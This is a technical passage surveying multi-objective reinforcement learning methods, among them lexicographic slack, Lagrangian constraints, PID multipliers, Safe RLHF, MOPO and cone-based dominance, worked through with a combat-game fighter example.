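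Vamplew and colleagues reported this failure in 2011. According to Tercan and Prabhu's summary, thresholded Q-learning did much better than weighted sums when most or all of the front was concave, but worse when the agent earned rewards before the end of an episode. As a direction for research, Tercan and Prabhu suggest a possible remedy, which is to include the reward earned so far in the state. The agent would then have many more states to learn about.

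Tercan and Prabhu found a further failure in tasks where the agent earns primary reward only by reaching a goal. In their maze, the primary objective is to reach the goal and the secondary objective is to avoid penalties. The shortest route takes two steps and crosses a penalty tile, and a four-step detour avoids the tile.

Without a discount, every action gets the full value for the primary objective, because the estimate assumes that the agent will act well afterwards. Even walking into a wall passes the threshold, since the agent could still go to the goal on its next move, so it can put off going there forever. Similarly, a fighter in a match with no time limit could keep retreating because it could still win later, and end up playing like E.

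When rewards are discounted, a threshold equal to the goal's reward causes the opposite problem. Only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. Every earlier action falls short, so the agent considers only speed and walks over the penalty tile.

Applying slack to each action doesn't help either. Let the goal be worth 1 and the discount factor be 0.9. At the start, the detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the direct route is worth 0.9, so the agent takes the detour only if the slack is at least 0.171. Next to the goal, stepping in is worth 1 and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9, so the slack must be below 0.1 to make the agent step in. No slack value meets both conditions. Tercan and Prabhu show that one exists only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1.

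This failure is easy to miss. Vamplew and colleagues tested thresholded Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, where the secondary objective is to save time. Tercan and Prabhu think this hid the problem, because the time objective gives the submarine an incentive to finish. A fighter whose secondary objective is to keep its distance has no such incentive.

Even an agent that reaches the goal may be unable to make sensible compromises. In a longer maze, four rows of penalty tiles block the way, and each takes two extra steps to avoid. Two rows carry a penalty of 5 and two a penalty of 4. A natural compromise is to go round the worse rows and cross the milder ones, but neither a threshold nor a uniform slack produces it. A threshold low enough to permit the first detour is met all the way to the goal, since values rise as the goal gets closer, so the agent goes round every row.

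Tercan and Prabhu also tried estimates based on what the agent would actually do next, instead of its best possible behaviour. The policy then kept oscillating.

### Slack in every state

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to the theory with a model called the lexicographic Markov decision process, which also lets the order of the objectives depend on the state. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner puts using those roads first and allows no slack. Otherwise it puts travel time first, but may accept a somewhat longer journey to include more of those roads.

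Their algorithm assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities. It computes the best achievable value of the primary objective in every state, then removes every action that falls short of the best by more than an allowance η. It repeats these steps for each later objective, using only the remaining actions.

The allowance applies at every step, so losses can accumulate. An agent that gives up η at each step loses at most

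$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

over the whole run. Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which limits the total loss to δ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of 0.02 leaves an allowance of 0.0002 per action.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this bound can't be improved. If an agent has one state and two actions, and one action always gives η more reward than the other, always taking the worse action loses exactly η/(1 − γ). If a studio set the allowance itself to 0.02, the bound would only limit the total loss to 2, which guarantees nothing because a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

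An allowance of 0.0002 protects the win rate, but it can leave most of the slack unused. For instance, a fighter may have one chance, at the start of each match, to take a position that lets it keep much more distance but lowers its win rate by 0.01. The studio accepts a total loss of 0.02, so it would want the fighter to take this position. The algorithm rules it out because that single action would lower the win rate by 50 times the allowance.

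Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, report a general result of this kind that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein published in 2015. Restricting actions state by state can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one the total slack allows. A small enough allowance limits the loss on the primary objective, but not on the secondary ones. Tercan and Prabhu add that Pineda and colleagues thought larger allowances could still be useful in practice, even though they remove the guarantee on the primary objective.

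Pineda and colleagues also proposed a method that measures slack over the whole policy. It first finds the highest win rate achievable from the start of the match, then maximises distance while letting the win rate fall below that value by no more than the slack. The second step is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one total reward while keeping another from falling below a limit. Some policy can always meet this limit, because it is never higher than the best achievable win rate.

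The best policy under such a rule may have to randomise. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The first has a primary cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the second has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, a deterministic agent must always take the first route. A randomising agent can take the second route 30% of the time, which lowers the secondary cost from 1 to 0.7. The studio would gain very little. With a slack of 0.02, it could use B in 13 matches out of 14 and C in the other, which would raise the average distance from 0.60 to about 0.61. If the studio wants a deterministic policy, finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

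Slack is also useful when the secondary objective is to avoid harm that the designer didn't foresee. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein let an operating agent learn from feedback which of its actions have negative side effects. The agent then avoids these effects as far as the slack on its main task permits. They report that this worked in three test domains.

Skalse and colleagues developed a learning version of state-by-state slack for agents that don't know the transition probabilities. They proved that it converges to the strict lexicographic optimum if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. The designer generally can't know that difference in advance. The tolerance here is meant to keep small estimation errors from deciding between actions that are really equal, not to improve style.

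For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues still bound the loss on the two highest-ranked objectives, compared with a strictly optimal policy, but they cannot bound the loss on a third. A looser tolerance on winning, the first objective, gives the agent more actions to choose from for the second, so it loses little on the second. But the action it chooses may have any value on the third.

### Gradients that respect the order

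Methods that adjust the policy directly can evaluate it over whole matches, which avoids many of the problems of evaluating single actions. But they still have to combine several gradients without a utility function.

Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm computes the gradient of the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, or of the last objective if all the thresholds are met. It then changes the gradient's direction just enough that a small step won't lower any higher-ranked objective. If there is no such direction, it stops.

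In a policy with two parameters, the win rate might rise fastest in the direction (1, 0) and distance in the direction (−1, 1). Following the distance gradient would reduce the win rate. Removing the component that opposes the win-rate gradient leaves (0, 1), which increases distance without changing the win rate, at least for a very small step. Real steps are larger and can still reduce the win rate if it curves downwards in this direction. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the step slightly towards the win-rate gradient, by an angle that the designer chooses. An optional rule lets the algorithm reduce an objective that is already above its threshold.

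They tested the method on tasks where thresholded Q-learning fails. In a maze where avoiding penalties came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding penalties second, only 4 of 10 did so after 4,000 episodes. In Fruit Tree Navigation, a six-objective benchmark where the agent searches a tree for a particular leaf, the method found the leaf when the tilt angle was set correctly. With no tilt it failed, as did thresholded Q-learning.

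Success in 4 of 10 runs on a small maze is modest, but the alternative never succeeds there. Tercan and Prabhu used REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient algorithms, and expect more stable ones to do better.

Skalse and colleagues use a weight that changes during training. For the combat game, the agent would first learn to win and record the win rate W̄ it had reached. It would then improve distance while keeping its win rate above W̄ less a small tolerance δ. In simplified form, the updates to the network's parameters θ and to the weight λ on winning are

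$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\nabla d + \lambda \nabla W), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{W} - \delta - W)\big)$$

where α and β are small step sizes. If W̄ is 0.95, δ is 0.02 and the win rate has dropped to 0.90, λ rises by 0.03α at each update. It keeps rising for as long as the fighter wins too little, so no gain in distance can outweigh the lost wins for good. When the fighter wins more than it has to, λ falls and distance counts for more.

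At any moment the agent is therefore maximising an ordinary weighted sum, which has a gradient. No utility function represents strict priority, but the method doesn't need one because the priority comes from how the weight changes. In practice, the agent trains on all the objectives together instead of finishing one before starting the next. It uses slower learning rates for the lower-ranked objectives and shrinks the tolerance towards zero.

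Skalse and colleagues applied this scheme to two standard methods, A2C and PPO. A2C is closely related to A3C, the algorithm that EMOGI uses, and PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. The researchers proved that the lexicographic versions have the same convergence guarantees as the originals, though these guarantees hold only under fairly restrictive conditions.

They then compared these two versions and a neural-network version of their Q-learning method with three algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. Safety was the primary objective and performance the secondary one. They ran each algorithm ten times in each of three environments.

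- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. The lexicographic Q-learner was among the safer methods and earned about as much reward as ordinary algorithms that ignored safety. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO reduced the cost further but earned less.
- In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The lexicographic Q-learner was the safest method and earned no reward. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO earned the most, and were about as safe as two of the three constrained methods.
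- In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, though all of them learned to earn more reward.

The GridNav result resembles the choice of A over B. An agent can avoid unsafe squares very well if it doesn't have to reach a goal, and strict priority doesn't penalise it for failing to reach one.

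Skalse and colleagues say the agents in Intersection failed gracefully, because they still optimised the second objective when the first was too difficult. This would be welcome in a game, where a fighter that can't beat its opponent can still fight with style, but it is less reassuring in a car. Strict priority lets performance decide only between policies that are equally safe, but these agents learned to reach their destinations more often without learning to avoid collisions.

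## Constraints and target levels

Under a constraint, the agent maximises one objective while keeping another at or above a minimum level. The studio can constrain either objective. If it maximises win rate among fighters that keep a distance of at least 0.5, it picks B. If it maximises distance among fighters that win at least 75% of their matches, it picks C.

### Which objective gets the limit

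Both rules could be described as putting winning first. Under the first, the studio maximises win rate, but the distance limit takes precedence. A doesn't keep enough distance, so if only A and E were available, this rule would pick E, which never wins. Even with all six fighters, the rule picks D at a distance limit of 0.75 and E at 0.9.

The second rule works like a threshold of 0.75 on win rate. It gives the studio C instead of B. C wins 14 fewer matches in every hundred than B but improves distance by 0.10.

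Which objective to constrain depends on what "primary" means. If a fighter is useless unless it wins often enough, the limit belongs on win rate. If the studio would reject any fighter without the right style and wants the strongest of those that have it, the limit belongs on distance. The studio can also set both limits and then maximise win rate. B, C and F meet both limits, and B has the highest win rate of the three.

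### Training with a multiplier

The constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions C₁, C₂, … to the ordinary model, each with a limit b₁, b₂, …. The agent looks for

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where J is the expected total reward and each J with a subscript is an expected total cost. A minimum on a reward fits this form too. If every match that the fighter doesn't win costs 1, a limit of 0.25 on the cost requires a win rate of at least 0.75. For tasks that never end, Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies the limits to the average cost per step.

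The usual training method replaces the constraint with a penalty whose size changes during training. When the studio maximises distance d subject to a win rate W of at least 0.75, the agent maximises the Lagrangian

$$L = d + \lambda\,(W - 0.75)$$

The weight λ is called the multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The changing weight that Skalse and colleagues place on winning is such a multiplier.

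Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent plays some matches and estimates its win rate and distance.
2. The algorithm replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(0.75 − W)), where α is a step size, so the price rises when the fighter wins too little.
3. The agent changes its policy to increase L at the new price.

Suppose that the agent can switch immediately to whichever of the six fighters has the highest L, that λ starts at 0, and that α is 0.2.

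| Round | λ at the start | Best fighter | Win rate | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | E | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | E | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | E | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | C | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.38 | C | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.37 | E | 0 | 0.52 |
| 13 | 0.52 | C | 0.80 | 0.51 |

From round 13, the pattern repeats, with fifteen rounds of C and then one of E. C wins slightly more often than the limit requires, so the penalty for losing gradually falls until running away becomes the better choice again.

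Over a full cycle, the average win rate is 0.75 and the average distance is 0.72, slightly more than C keeps. An agent that chose C in 15 matches out of 16 and E in the other would achieve the same averages, and no other mixture of the six policies does better within the limit. But a studio ships the policy it has when training stops, and if that happens after a round of E, the fighter never wins. The studio can avoid this by saving every policy and choosing among those that meet the limit.

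### Why training overshoots

A second kind of oscillation occurs because real agents can't switch policies instantly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain it using control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as the agent violates the constraint, even if the agent is already improving. The multiplier is therefore at its peak when the agent meets the limit, and it pushes the agent well inside. It then falls until the agent violates the constraint again, by which point it is too low.

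The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise and g(x) the violation. If the parameters follow the gradient and λ grows at the rate αg, then

$$\ddot{\mathbf{x}} + A\,\dot{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha\, g(\mathbf{x})\, \nabla g = 0$$

The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit like a spring. The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of f and g, acts as friction. With enough friction the oscillations die out, but the ordinary method does not guarantee this.

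Stooke and colleagues add friction by computing the multiplier from three terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running total of violations (which can't fall below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The ordinary method uses only the I term. The Δ term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The ∂ term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

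The experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and must limit their contact with hazards. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most environments. Making the multiplier respond faster removed the oscillations but lowered the final reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the first term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings.

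Other researchers had less success with this method. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes the ordinary and three-term updates as special cases.

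Even a stable multiplier controls only the average cost. In a driving task from Safety Gym, *Saute RL* reports an average cost of 16.65 per episode for an ordinary Lagrangian method, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 64. The paper's method, which lets the agent observe how much of its allowance is left, had an average cost of 0.22 and only slightly lower reward.

### When no policy meets the limit

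Suppose the studio demands a win rate of 0.97, which none of the six fighters reaches. The violation is positive in every round, so λ grows without bound. Stooke and colleagues divide the Lagrangian by 1 + λ to keep the training steps a reasonable size. As λ grows, reward's share of the objective shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually pursues only the constraint. The studio therefore gets A, which has one extra win in a hundred matches but hardly any distance.

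With the same step size as before, the agent would prefer B for about 8,200 rounds, until λ passed 50, when it would switch to A. The studio would probably stop before then and ship B, and might never learn that its limit was impossible to meet.

The same process is much more harmful when the limit is on distance instead. If the studio asks for more distance than any fighter can keep, the agent ends up maximising distance, like E.

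Limits that are merely strict can also make it hard to earn reward. Earlier work on Safety Gym allowed a cost of 25 per episode. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit to 0 and found that the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward, which it attributes to unstable training.

### Building targets into dominance

Evolutionary algorithms don't need a multiplier, because they can build a limit into the comparison between policies. Deb and colleagues included one such comparison, constraint domination, in NSGA-II. It has three rules:

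1. A policy that meets all the limits beats one that doesn't.
2. If neither policy meets them all, the one with the smaller total violation wins.
3. If both do, ordinary Pareto dominance applies.

With a limit of 0.75 on win rate, A, B and C form the first layer, followed by F, then D, then E. If there are three places, the algorithm keeps A, B and C instead of A, D and E. With a limit of 0.5 on distance instead, B, C, D and E come first and A comes last.

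In early generations, the population may have no policy that wins 75% of its matches. Constraint domination then ranks policies by win rate alone, which produced the lowest best score on Tennis. If the limit is impossible to meet, the ranking stays this way for the whole run.

Fonseca and Fleming (1998) give every objective a goal and a priority. Their method compares two policies on the highest-priority objectives first and moves down a level only if both policies meet all their goals there, or if they are equal on the goals they miss. With win rate on the upper level and distance on the lower, the method gives the thresholded lexicographic order. A studio that also values a win rate above the goal can list win rate on both levels, which gives much the same ranking as constraint domination.

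Objectives can also share a level. The method then compares policies on the goals they miss and ignores differences on goals that both meet. With goals of 0.80 for win rate and 0.50 for distance, F beats D because both meet the distance goal and F comes closer to the win-rate goal, even though D keeps more distance. B and C meet both goals and beat every other fighter.

Molina and colleagues (2009) use a single target point in a relation called g-dominance. A policy is preferred if it reaches the target on every objective, or if it is at or below the target on every objective. Preferred policies beat all others, and Pareto dominance decides between policies within each group. With the target (0.80, 0.50), g-dominance keeps only B and C, because they reach both levels and A, D, E and F each reach only one.

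Preferring policies that miss every target makes the relation usable when the target lies beyond the front, where no policy can reach it. The part of the front nearest to such a target falls short on every objective.

The table shows which fighters come first under each rule as the target changes. For constraint domination, both target levels are limits, and the total violation is the plain sum of the shortfalls.

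| Rule | Target (0.80, 0.50) | Target (0.85, 0.67) | Target (0.30, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint domination | B, C | C | D |
| Goals with equal priority | B, C | B, C | D |
| Goals with win rate first | C | B | D |
| g-dominance | B, C | F | D |

The middle target is slightly too ambitious. Constraint domination ranks C above B because C misses by 0.05 of win rate and B by 0.07 of distance, a comparison that treats the two units as interchangeable. g-dominance does much worse, because it discards C and keeps F, although C is better than F on both objectives. B and C each reach one level and miss the other, but F misses both, which gives it preferred status. This particular mistake would disappear in a denser population, because some policy between B and C would fall just short of both levels and dominate F.

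The last target requires too few wins, and every rule ranks D first. No comparison rule can correct a target that doesn't describe what the studio wants. A more extreme target also doesn't always have a more extreme effect. G-dominance reduces to Pareto dominance if every policy reaches the target, or if every policy misses it on both objectives.

### Safe RLHF

Developers of language models face a similar choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses every request does no harm, but it is useless. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

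*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives. Annotators ranked responses independently for each objective and labelled every response safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They used the safety labels to set the cost model's zero point, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below.

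"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" aims to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response, a score for its harmfulness, at or below zero. This is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so the paper instead requires the average cost to be below zero by at least an adjustable margin. With no margin, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. The paper solves the relaxed problem with a Lagrange multiplier.

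Three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, reduced the share of its responses that annotators marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. In Elo ratings based on human judgments, the final model scored 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. The researchers built the test prompts themselves, partly from the attacks they had collected during training.

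Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. Another fixed weight might still work, because if the agent may randomise, the solution to the constrained problem also maximises a weighted sum, with the final multiplier as the weight. The multiplier's practical advantage may be that one run is enough to find a good weight, while a search over fixed weights needs a run for each.

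*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change different parts of this approach. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off when the model generates text.

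Safe RLHF also involves training three models, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites the memory and computation this takes as a reason for its alternative. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes the original Safe RLHF formulation as the standard constrained problem for language models.

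### Limits on preferences

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply constraints without training reward models. Their method, MOPO, learns from a fixed set of response pairs, with a label for each objective that tells which response people preferred. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ E\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\big[q_k(y \succ y')\big] \ge b_k$$

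p is the probability that people prefer the model's response y to a comparison response y′ on the primary objective, and q_k is the same probability for secondary objective k. A limit of 0.5 on harmlessness would require people to judge the model's response less harmful at least half the time. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

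With the multipliers fixed, MOPO raises the probability of responses that score well on p plus the weighted sum of the q_k, and lowers the probability of the others. If the model falls short on a secondary objective, that objective's multiplier rises. A finite dataset can make a model look better than it is, so MOPO applies the limit to a pessimistic estimate of each q_k.

In the main experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, Agnihotri and colleagues maximise helpfulness and put the limit on harmlessness, as in Safe RLHF. They call helpfulness the primary objective, whereas a developer using Safe RLHF might say that safety comes first. Both descriptions fit the same problem, so a designer can't tell from the label "primary" which objective takes priority when the two conflict.

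The MOPO experiments used five open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, trained on an assistant task and on summarising Reddit posts. Separate reward models scored the results, and the scores were averaged over five runs. On Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness. PARM, a single model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as input, scored 0.45 and 0.48, and MODPO, which trains on a weighted combination of objectives, scored 0.35 and 0.33.

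The results of Agnihotri and colleagues only partly support their claim that MOPO Pareto-dominates the alternatives. Their main table covers twenty combinations of model and objective pair. In twelve, the average scores of the multiplier version of MOPO dominate those of all four rival methods. In four, at least one rival dominates MOPO, and in the other four, at least one is incomparable with it. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs.

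A test with three objectives had a similar outcome.

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |

MOPO is better than PARM on the first two objectives and worse on harmlessness, so neither dominates. A developer who puts safety first might well choose PARM. MOPO could perhaps match PARM's harmlessness with a stricter limit, but it would lose some helpfulness.

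### Where the levels come from

Safe RLHF has a natural constraint level of zero because people had already labeled which responses were unsafe. That zero is still approximate, since the cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round of training but only about 85% in the next two.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that sufficiently high limits lead to a Pareto-optimal solution, if a solution exists. They consider this condition too conservative and think it requires too much computation to check in practice. MOPO instead resets each limit at regular intervals to a fraction β of the level its earlier policy achieved.

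This has the same weakness as slack measured from the most recent fighter. With β = 0.95, a model that fell to its limit before every reset would be down to 60% of its starting level after ten resets. Agnihotri and colleagues report stable results across a range of β values and intervals, so the drift may not occur in practice, but the rule doesn't prevent it. A developer who cares about a particular level of harmlessness should fix that level in advance.

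The designer can also try many levels. If the studio maximises win rate and moves the distance limit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it gets A twice, B five times, C once, D once and E twice. This recovers the whole front, including D, even though no weighted sum ranks D alone in first place. Lagrangian training would not find D this way, because for any fixed multiplier it maximises a weighted sum. With the limit at 0.8, it would switch between C and E.

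Agnihotri and colleagues use such a sweep to draw MOPO's front for a small model by varying the limit on the second objective. The sweep gives the designer a set of policies, but the designer still has to choose among them, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. After its sweep, the studio again has A to E and must decide how much distance it wants. It can save some training by trying only levels it might accept, such as win rates of 0.75 or more, which never lead to D or E.

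The multipliers from these runs can help the studio choose its limits, because each one measures how much the optimised objective worsens when a limit is tightened slightly. If the studio may randomise between fighters, raising the required win rate by 0.01 worsens distance by about 0.007 anywhere between 0.80 and 0.94, but raising it from 0.94 to 0.95 worsens distance by 0.50. A studio that had planned to require 95% because it is a round number would probably settle for 94%.

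## Limits on how much a secondary objective can count

A studio that can't name a minimum win rate may still know the most wins it would give up for a given gain in style. Suppose it would never lose more than 0.10 of win rate to gain 0.10 of distance. This limit rules out every exchange rate above 1, which is enough to discard C, D, E and F without fixing the exact rate.

### An interval of exchange rates

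Let a be the exchange rate, the amount of win rate that one unit of distance is worth. The studio gives an interval for a, and policy x dominates policy y if

$$W_x + a\,d_x \ \ge\ W_y + a\,d_y \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in the interval, with } > \text{ for at least one } a$$

For any fixed a, this compares two weighted sums. The relation requires the dominating alternative's sum to be at least as large as the other's for every a in the interval.

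If a ranges from 0 to 1, B dominates C, because B's win rate is 0.14 higher and C's extra 0.10 of distance is worth at most 0.10 of win rate. If a ranges from 0 to 2, the extra distance could be worth up to 0.20, more than B's lead, so B and C are incomparable and the studio keeps both.

| Highest rate allowed (lowest is 0) | Fighters kept |
|---|---|
| up to 0.02 | A |
| above 0.02, up to 1.4 | A, B |
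| above 1.4, up to 2.67 | A, B, C |
| above 2.67 | A, B, C, D, E |

The studio doesn't need to know its highest rate precisely, since everything between 0.02 and 1.4 gives the same result.

An interval that starts at 0 always keeps A, because it allows for a studio that doesn't care about distance. A studio that would gladly lose one match in a hundred for 0.50 more distance has a rate above 0.02. With an interval from 0.02 to 1, B dominates A as well and is the only fighter left. The upper limit removes fighters that lose too often, and the lower limit removes those that win slightly more often but have much less style.

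Checking every rate in the interval sounds laborious, but the two end points are enough. The advantage of x over y is (W_x − W_y) + a(d_x − d_y), which is a straight line when plotted against a. A straight line that is at or above zero at both ends is at or above zero in between, and if it is zero at both ends it is zero throughout. The relation is therefore ordinary Pareto dominance on two new scores:

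$$W + a_{\min}\,d \qquad \text{and} \qquad W + a_{\max}\,d$$

So the studio can give these scores to NSGA-II without changing the algorithm. With *a* from 0 to 1, A and B form the first layer, and C alone forms the second. If there are three places, NSGA-II now keeps A, B and C instead of A, D and E.

### The geometry

With win rate on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis, a step from one policy to another is a Pareto improvement if it goes right, up, or in any direction between the two. These directions form a 90° cone. Any step outside the cone, such as the one from C to B, which goes right and slightly down, leads to an incomparable or worse policy.

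Bounding the exchange rate a widens the cone. When a ranges from 0 to 2, the cone's angle is about 117°. When a ranges from 0 to 1, the angle is 135°, and the cone includes directions up to 45° below the horizontal. The step from C to B points about 36° below the horizontal, so only the wider cone contains it. If the studio shrinks the interval to a single rate, the cone opens to 180° and the relation becomes a comparison of weighted sums.

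A wider cone leaves fewer pairs of policies incomparable. If the step between two random policies were equally likely to point in any direction, half of all pairs would be incomparable under Pareto dominance, 35% when a ranges from 0 to 2, and 25% when a ranges from 0 to 1.

Emmerich and Deutz name two properties that all orders of this kind share. Adding the same amounts to both vector returns doesn't change which is better, and neither does multiplying both by the same positive number. They credit V. Noghin with proving that any partial order with both properties comes from a cone. Strict lexicographic order is one example, and its cone contains every direction that improves the primary objective, plus the direction that improves the secondary objective while leaving the primary unchanged.

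The definition uses weighted sums, but the exchange rate in the studio's utility function might vary, for instance if the first bit of distance matters more than the last. Suppose x dominates y. Each small step along the straight line from y to x changes utility in proportion to the change in win rate plus a times the change in distance, where a is the exchange rate at that point. If a stays inside the interval along the whole line, no step lowers utility, so x is at least as good as y. The studio can therefore safely discard y for any smooth, increasing utility function whose exchange rate never leaves the interval.

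### Versions of the idea

The general theory dates to 1974, when P. L. Yu studied which solutions remain non-dominated if a cone defines dominance. His framework allows a different cone at every point. Later proposals differ mostly in how the designer describes the cone and in its purpose.

Noghin's theory of the relative importance of criteria starts from a single statement, such as "we would always give up q of distance to gain p of win rate". This statement adds one direction to the Pareto cone, which is equivalent to restricting a to the interval from 0 to p/q. It is perhaps the most natural way to make "winning comes first" precise. It sets no lower limit above 0, so it never removes A.

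Guided dominance requires the designer to state the most that one unit of each objective could be worth in units of the other. Branke, Kaussler and Schmeck (2001), in *Guidance in evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, justify this by noting that exact weights are hard to give before the alternatives are known. Branke (2008), in *Consideration of Partial User Preferences in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, describes a shortcut that replaces the two objectives with two weighted sums. A related method infers limits on the weights from a few alternatives that the designer has ranked, and can produce the same dominance relation.

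With two objectives, alpha-domination is mathematically identical to guided dominance, but it has a different purpose. In *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*, Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001) wanted to stop evolutionary algorithms from filling up with bad solutions that hardly any others dominate. They compare the limits to bounds on an exchange rate. Few people know the exact rate between the dollar and the euro, but a dollar is surely worth at least 0.1 euros and a euro at least 0.1 dollars. Limits this loose express almost no preference, but they can still remove a solution that is terrible on one objective and marginally better on another.

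One demonstration of the problem uses two variables, x and y, each between −50 and 50, and three quantities to minimise: x², (x − 20)² and y². The best solutions all have y = 0, with x between 0 and 20. The point (8, 40) has a very poor third score of 1,600, but another point can dominate it only if x is exactly 8, because any other x makes one of the first two scores worse. An algorithm that changes x by random amounts will essentially never hit 8 exactly. Points like this make up about 20% of the search space, and a Pareto-based algorithm with a population of 100 ended up scattered across that region.

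Ikeda and colleagues then ran the algorithm with alpha-domination, which adds a fraction α of the other two scores to each score. They tried three values of α.

| α | Range of x that remains optimal | Share of the true front |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5 to 15 | 50% |
| 1/9 | 2 to 18 | 80% |
| 1/100 | 0.2 to 19.8 | 98% |

With the largest α, the population came closest to the front but lost half of it. With the smallest, it kept nearly all of the front but also more bad solutions. For example, the point (12, 6) is worse than (8, 40) by 80 on the first score, better by 80 on the second and better by 1,564 on the third. At α = 1/9, the advantage on the third score outweighs the loss on the first. At α = 1/100, that advantage counts for only about 16, too little to offset the loss of 80, so (12, 6) does not dominate (8, 40).

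The results come from one artificial problem and are shown as plots of the final populations. Ikeda and colleagues themselves asked whether such solutions cause serious trouble in real applications.

Batista, Campelo and colleagues (2020), in *The Cone ε-Dominance*, object that alpha-domination has no formula for choosing α and doesn't guarantee a well-spread front. Their own relation also uses a cone, but it would suit the studio badly. It builds on ε-dominance, which divides the space of objectives into boxes of width ε and keeps at most one solution in each. A solution ε-dominates another if adding ε to its score on each objective would make it at least as good on all of them. With ε = 0.05, B ε-dominates A, since the added 0.05 is more than B's 0.01 shortfall in win rate.

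Batista and colleagues regard such removals as a defect. They want to keep solutions that are at the extremes of the front or where a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another, as A is. They keep the bonus but narrow the cone, so that a solution dominates extra solutions only if they are close to it. A parameter κ sets the cone's width, from ε-dominance at 0 to ordinary Pareto dominance at 1. At κ = 0.5, the value they recommend, B no longer dominates A.

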